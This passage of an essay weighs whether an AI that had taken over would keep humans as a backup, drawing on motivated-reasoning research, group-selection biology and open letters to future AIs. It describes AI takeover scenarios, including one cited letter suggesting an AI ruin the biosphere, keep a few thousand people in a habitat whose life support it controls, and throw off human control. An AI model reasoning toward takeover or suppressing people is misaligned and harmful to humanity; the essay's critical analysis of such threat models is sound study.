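Christiano guesses that the chance of serious trouble from people under guard is below one in a billion. If he is right, that chance is less than a thirtieth of the benefit in the first case, which would favour keeping people. But part of the danger comes after the guards have stopped, and his guess doesn't cover that.

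The same invented numbers give a rough idea of its size. People help the AI when they rebuild it with the right goals and nothing else would have. They can hurt it when they build an AI with the *wrong* goals and another backup would otherwise have succeeded. The chance of being in the second situation is

0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

which is about 900 times the benefit. Being in that situation isn't yet a loss, because the old AI's backup might wake first or defeat the newcomer. But if the people's AI won even once in every 900 such cases, it would wipe out the gain from keeping them. With *g* at one half, it would have to win about once in nine.

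The value of people as a backup depends largely on how soon the AI's other backup, a vault, would start. People who need decades to make a chip might restore the AI before a vault that waits for centuries, but not before one that starts within days. The AI could make itself safer by fitting all its vaults with short timers, and the more reliably they started, the fewer disasters there would be in which it needed people.

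## Whether the argument is wishful thinking

Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether people would be worth keeping, so anyone who wants the backup argument to work can choose numbers that make it work. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect wishful thinking in any argument that an AI would want humans around. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say people start with a "pleasant-feeling outcome" and then make up stories about why an AI might want it too. They would rather people first ask what the AI wants and how it could get that using few resources.

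They think the habit creates false optimism because all the effort goes into looking for good outcomes. Someone who spends an afternoon thinking of ways an AI might end up protecting humanity will probably find several, but will have spent no time on the far larger number of ways it might do something else. The number of scenarios doesn't settle how likely each one is, since a bridge can fall down in many ways and most bridges stay up, but the objection to one-sided effort doesn't depend on that number.

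A commenter had made a ruder version of the charge in 2012, when Sotala asked for examples of the claim that AIs will need us. The commenter wanted to hear any reason that wasn't obviously wishful thinking, but had only seen ones from second-rate science fiction by someone who "really really wants to believe humanity is Very Special".

### How motives affect reasoning

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing arguments so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. The classic account is Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", which argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The motive affects how they build the case, including which memories they search, which rules of thumb they use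 and how hard they look for flaws. Because they have done some real reasoning, they feel that they have been objective.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, presumably because the article didn't threaten them.

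If Kunda is right, the backup argument is the kind of case someone looking for reassurance would build. Solar storms and common-cause failures are real, and that person could collect many facts about them. The sign of that motive would be the questions they didn't ask, such as whose goals the rebuilt AI would have.

Later research supports Kunda in part. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined the results of 51 experiments, which had over 18,000 participants in total, and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their political side. Liberals and conservatives did this about equally. But Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that many such experiments can't separate what people want from what they already believe. Someone with good reason to think a claim is false may sensibly doubt a study that supports it. Kunda's coffee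 drinkers might have had such a reason if they had drunk coffee for years and felt fine.

The evidence is mixed on whether hoping for an outcome makes people think it more likely. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007 and found a reliable effect in simple card-guessing games, but little good evidence of it elsewhere. In 2024, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported a clearer result. Participants threatened with electric shocks were worse at recognising patterns that meant a shock was coming than patterns that didn't. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to make out. Paying participants to be accurate helped only when extra effort could make the answer clearer.

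People seem likely to be prone to wishful thinking about superintelligence, because it is frightening and ambiguous, and extra effort doesn't make it much clearer. But judging flickering patterns in a laboratory is very different from judging an argument with six premises. Some people do find such arguments comforting. One reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, the open letter by Miller and colleagues, had been in hospital with anxiety about AI and wrote that its arguments had really helped. It is good that they helped the reader, but that isn't evidence about what an AI would do.

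### The biologists and the beetles

Yudkowsky often compares this kind of mistake to one from biology. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding so that their group won't run out of food. He argued that groups that bred without restraint would starve and restrained groups would take their place. But an animal that breeds freely leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so restraint tends to disappear from the group. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Levels of Selection*, the basic premise of Darwinian selection is that it acts on differences among individuals in a population, although some authors argue that it acts at other levels too. Most biologists came to reject Wynne-Edwards's account.

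Selection between groups can still have large effects if somebody makes it strong enough. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, the biologist Michael Wade (1976) bred flour beetles in many small, separate populations. Every 37 days, he started new populations from those with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. He also kept a control series to see the effect of selection within populations alone. The treatments often diverged within three or four generations.

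Wade later found that the beetles in the small populations ate more of one another's young, though this was only one of several traits that had changed. Somebody who shared Wynne-Edwards's hopes might have expected them to lay fewer eggs and live quietly. Cannibalism could plausibly help explain why the populations were small, because it can make a big difference to a beetle population. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes strains of a related species that differ genetically in how much they eat each other. The differences had lasted for over two decades without further selection.

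Yudkowsky argues that the biologists mistakenly assumed natural selection would favor a solution they themselves liked. The comparison with AI holds here, because an AI protecting its goal from disaster would choose whatever backup protected that goal best, whether or not people found it attractive. A free and flourishing humanity is like the beetles having fewer offspring, while conditioned caretakers or a freezer full of embryos are more like the cannibalism.

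But Wade did get small populations. Someone who expected restraint would have been right that the populations would be small but wrong about how the beetles would keep them small. Similarly, someone could be right that an AI would keep a human backup but be far too optimistic about life in it. Wishful thinking may distort people's idea of *how* they would survive more than their estimate of whether they would.

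Unlike natural selection, a superintelligence can prepare for a disaster that has never happened, so the comparison fails on this point. That no species keeps another in reserve against its own extinction is therefore very little evidence about whether an AI would. Wade also knew what he was selecting for, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. The beetles are a single vivid example, which shows that people can make this mistake but not how often they do.

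### Whether the motive matters

People can want something to be true and be right about it. A patient who hopes that a lump is harmless is often right, and her doctor can check with a biopsy. Whether the premises of the backup argument are true likewise doesn't depend on who proposed them or why.

The motive does affect how impressed we should be that somebody has come up with an argument at all. Suppose that before hearing any arguments, you give a 10 percent chance that an AI would keep people as a backup. A determined optimist might find a good-sounding reason 90 percent of the time if it were true, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. By Bayes's rule, hearing that the optimist has found one should raise your estimate to

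(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. An impartial searcher might find such a reason half the time if it were true and only 5 percent of the time if it weren't. The same calculation would then give about 53 percent. These numbers are invented, and in any case they matter only until you can examine the argument for yourself. After that, the searcher's motives have much less to add.

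It also isn't clear that the people who make the backup argument are optimists. A. Nobody, who wrote the fullest version, thinks its conclusion is unlikely, and Sotala was collecting examples for a survey. Another commenter told Sotala in 2012 that an AI needing humans isn't the same thing as a good outcome. Someone making up a comforting story could surely have imagined something more pleasant than a garden where an AI decides who may have children.

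Pessimists have motives too. Someone who has predicted extinction for years has a reputation to protect, and a campaigner may worry that any hopeful argument will make people complacent. Some pessimists may also enjoy feeling less sentimental than everybody else. These motives don't make them wrong, but if a motive were enough to dismiss an argument, we would have to dismiss theirs as well.

People's motives are hard to establish, so it seems better to test the argument with three questions that don't depend on them. Would the same reasoning persuade people to keep another species as their own backup? Would someone who looked just as hard for reasons against keeping people find stronger ones? And would someone who started from the AI's goal, without thinking about people, end up choosing people as the backup?

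### Chimpanzees as a backup for civilisation

The backup argument implies that people should be protecting chimpanzees as insurance against human extinction. If humanity died out, chimpanzees might survive, and their descendants might one day become intelligent enough to build a civilisation. Chimpanzees take up little of the world's land, and the future of civilisation is worth a lot.

Hardly anybody protects chimpanzees as a backup for humanity. People hunt them and clear their forests, and the species is endangered. Those who protect them mostly do so because they care about chimpanzees or about wildlife in general.

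The comparison is unfair in one way, because people have already built AI of some kind and chimpanzees have never built a civilisation. They might take a very long time to build one, since our last common ancestor with them lived at least six million years ago. But the comparison does hold for goals. A chimpanzee civilisation wouldn't bring back anybody's language, religion or grandchildren. It would be some consolation to a person who simply wanted intelligent life to exist, just as an AI that valued knowledge would gain something from almost any successor.

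When people plan for the collapse of civilisation, they put seeds in a vault in Svalbard, write manuals, and propose refuges to house other people. They try to preserve the things they value, or people who share their values, so an AI that did the same would store copies of itself.

On the other hand, people are poor optimisers who neglect many easy precautions, so their neglect of this one doesn't show that a superintelligence would neglect it too. The example mainly suggests that the argument is less persuasive when somebody else is the backup, as we would expect if its appeal came partly from wanting to survive.

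### Looking as hard for reasons against

If a motive distorts the search for arguments, one remedy is to search just as hard for arguments on the other side. One writer did this by answering the letter from Miller and colleagues with a letter advising AIs not to preserve humanity, at least not in anything like its present numbers. The writer argues that an AI that might find a use for people later would need to keep only a few thousand, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them.

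The writer's best argument is that human rebels would have an advantage over the AI on any planet where they could live. Even a simple robot needs dozens of elements, and people could disrupt the supply of any of them, while people need only clean water, shelter and food to reproduce. The writer suggests that it might be safest for the AI to ruin the Earth's biosphere and keep its few thousand people in a space habitat, where it could turn off the life support if they caused trouble.

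The backup argument has a problem, because whatever might let people outlive the machines would also make them hard to suppress. Keeping them in a space habitat would deal with that danger, but people who relied on the AI for life support would be nearly useless as a backup.

A common objection to arguments from tiny probabilities is that the probabilities cancel out, since any small chance that people will be useful is matched by a small chance that they will be harmful. Turchin has a good reply, which is that they don't cancel because an AI can still kill people later but can't undo killing them. This is the option-value argument again, and it doesn't address what people might do once the AI has stopped.

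Searching equally hard for reasons on both sides does seem to turn up stronger reasons against keeping a large, free population, but the result is much less clear for a small group. The letter against preservation isn't impartial either. Its writer dwells on how cruelly people treat farm animals and hopes to help a future AI throw off human control. Two biased searches are useful only if somebody then weighs the reasons they found, since one list may be longer just because its writer had more time.

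### Starting from the AI's goal

Suppose we ask an engineer who has never heard of the backup argument to design something that will restart a paperclip-making AI after a disaster has stopped every computer. It has to survive the disaster and work without outside power. It should use few resources, stay harmless until the AI needs it, and restore the AI without changing its goal.

The engineer would probably think of sealed spares and mechanical timers, and might also think of people, because engineers often use people as a backup for machines. Airliners, for example, still carry pilots even though they fly on autopilot most of the time. So the general idea could occur to someone who wasn't thinking wishfully.

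But pilots make a good backup because they want the plane to land safely as much as the passengers do, and because airlines don't yet trust a machine to handle everything that might go wrong. The survivors of a disaster would not care about paperclips in the same way. A superintelligence could also presumably build machines that handled emergencies better than pilots do. People would meet the engineer's requirements for surviving the disaster and working without power, but they would be bad at staying harmless and restoring the goal unchanged.

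A superintelligent AI might keep people as a backup for a while after a takeover, before it had tested anything else. It is much harder to see how anyone reasoning from an AI that wants to make paperclips would conclude that it would let eight billion people live as they pleased. The closer an argument's conclusion gets to that, the more likely it seems that someone chose the conclusion in advance.

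### What the letters tell an AI

The open letters to future AIs are one-sided on purpose. Turchin admits that most of his arguments for obedience are weak, but includes them in the hope that at least one will work. He also asks the AI to imagine every possible reason to preserve humanity. Miller and colleagues end their letter by asking the AI for the most persuasive reasons it can think of to help humanity survive. One reader objected that Turchin would clearly argue for human survival whether or not it was in the AI's interest, so the AI should treat his arguments as weak evidence at best.

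Neither letter uses the backup argument. Turchin comes close when he says that people could look for bugs and restart a young AI after it had modified itself, and that an AI whose picture of the world changed might need humanity again. But he is describing maintenance by people in a working society, not survivors rebuilding an AI after a catastrophe. Miller and colleagues rely on option value, markets, simulations and aliens. The omission is a small point against the charge of wishful thinking, since people openly searching this hard for reasons to spare humanity might be expected to use the argument. But perhaps they thought of it and found it too weak even for a list like Turchin's.

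Turchin puts more weight on the possibility that the AI is in a simulation that tests how it treats people. He gives a chance of one half that it is in a simulation, one tenth that the simulation tests its behaviour, and one tenth that the test is about kindness to its creators. The product is 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the millionth of its resources that he asks the AI to use for people. Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, replied that an AI that cared only about the real world would act as if it were in the real world, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. The backup argument avoids this objection because it is about disasters in the real world.

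Even a good argument may be useless in a letter to an AI that can think of it without help. In the forum discussion *Should we publish arguments for the preservation of humanity*, one person replies that an AI would be much better than people at coming up with such arguments. Turchin accepts that a superintelligence would reach all of his conclusions by itself, but he is writing mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", which is more capable than people but not yet superintelligent, and might do something irreversible before it had thought things through. He estimates around a 1 percent chance that a message like his would make an unsafe AI safer.

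Vladimir Slepnev, who read Turchin's letter in 2017, told him that even a mildly superhuman AI could quickly dismiss most of it. Slepnev added that arguments from humanity's intellectual value would save only a handful of people, as lab rats. Turchin answered that a lab rat's life might feel like living in a beautiful and extremely interesting simulation, so it wasn't the worst outcome. Another reader thought the AI could protect itself by having an isolated copy read the letter first and deleting the copy if the letter harmed it.

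A superintelligence could still learn something from a letter that it couldn't work out from first principles, such as what the writers promise to do. Miller and colleagues promise to be kind to any superintelligence that treats humanity with respect, if it turns out to be in a simulation they have some power over. The AI would have to decide whether to believe them. The promise that would help the backup argument is that survivors would restore the AI with its old goals. Nobody alive today can make that promise for their great-grandchildren, and a superintelligence could probably predict better than we can what those great-grandchildren would do.

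Letters might also affect an AI by becoming part of the text it learns from. Chakrabarti hopes this will happen to his version, though he grants the AI will probably already know his arguments and be able to refute them. He also says the letter may be another example of living things' bias towards existing. If training on such letters did make an AI care about people, it would no longer be the indifferent AI that the backup argument is about.

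In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, Paul Shepherd, founder of the company We Build Bots, suggests that we persuade the people building AI now, rather than a future AI, so that nobody ever has to bargain with one.
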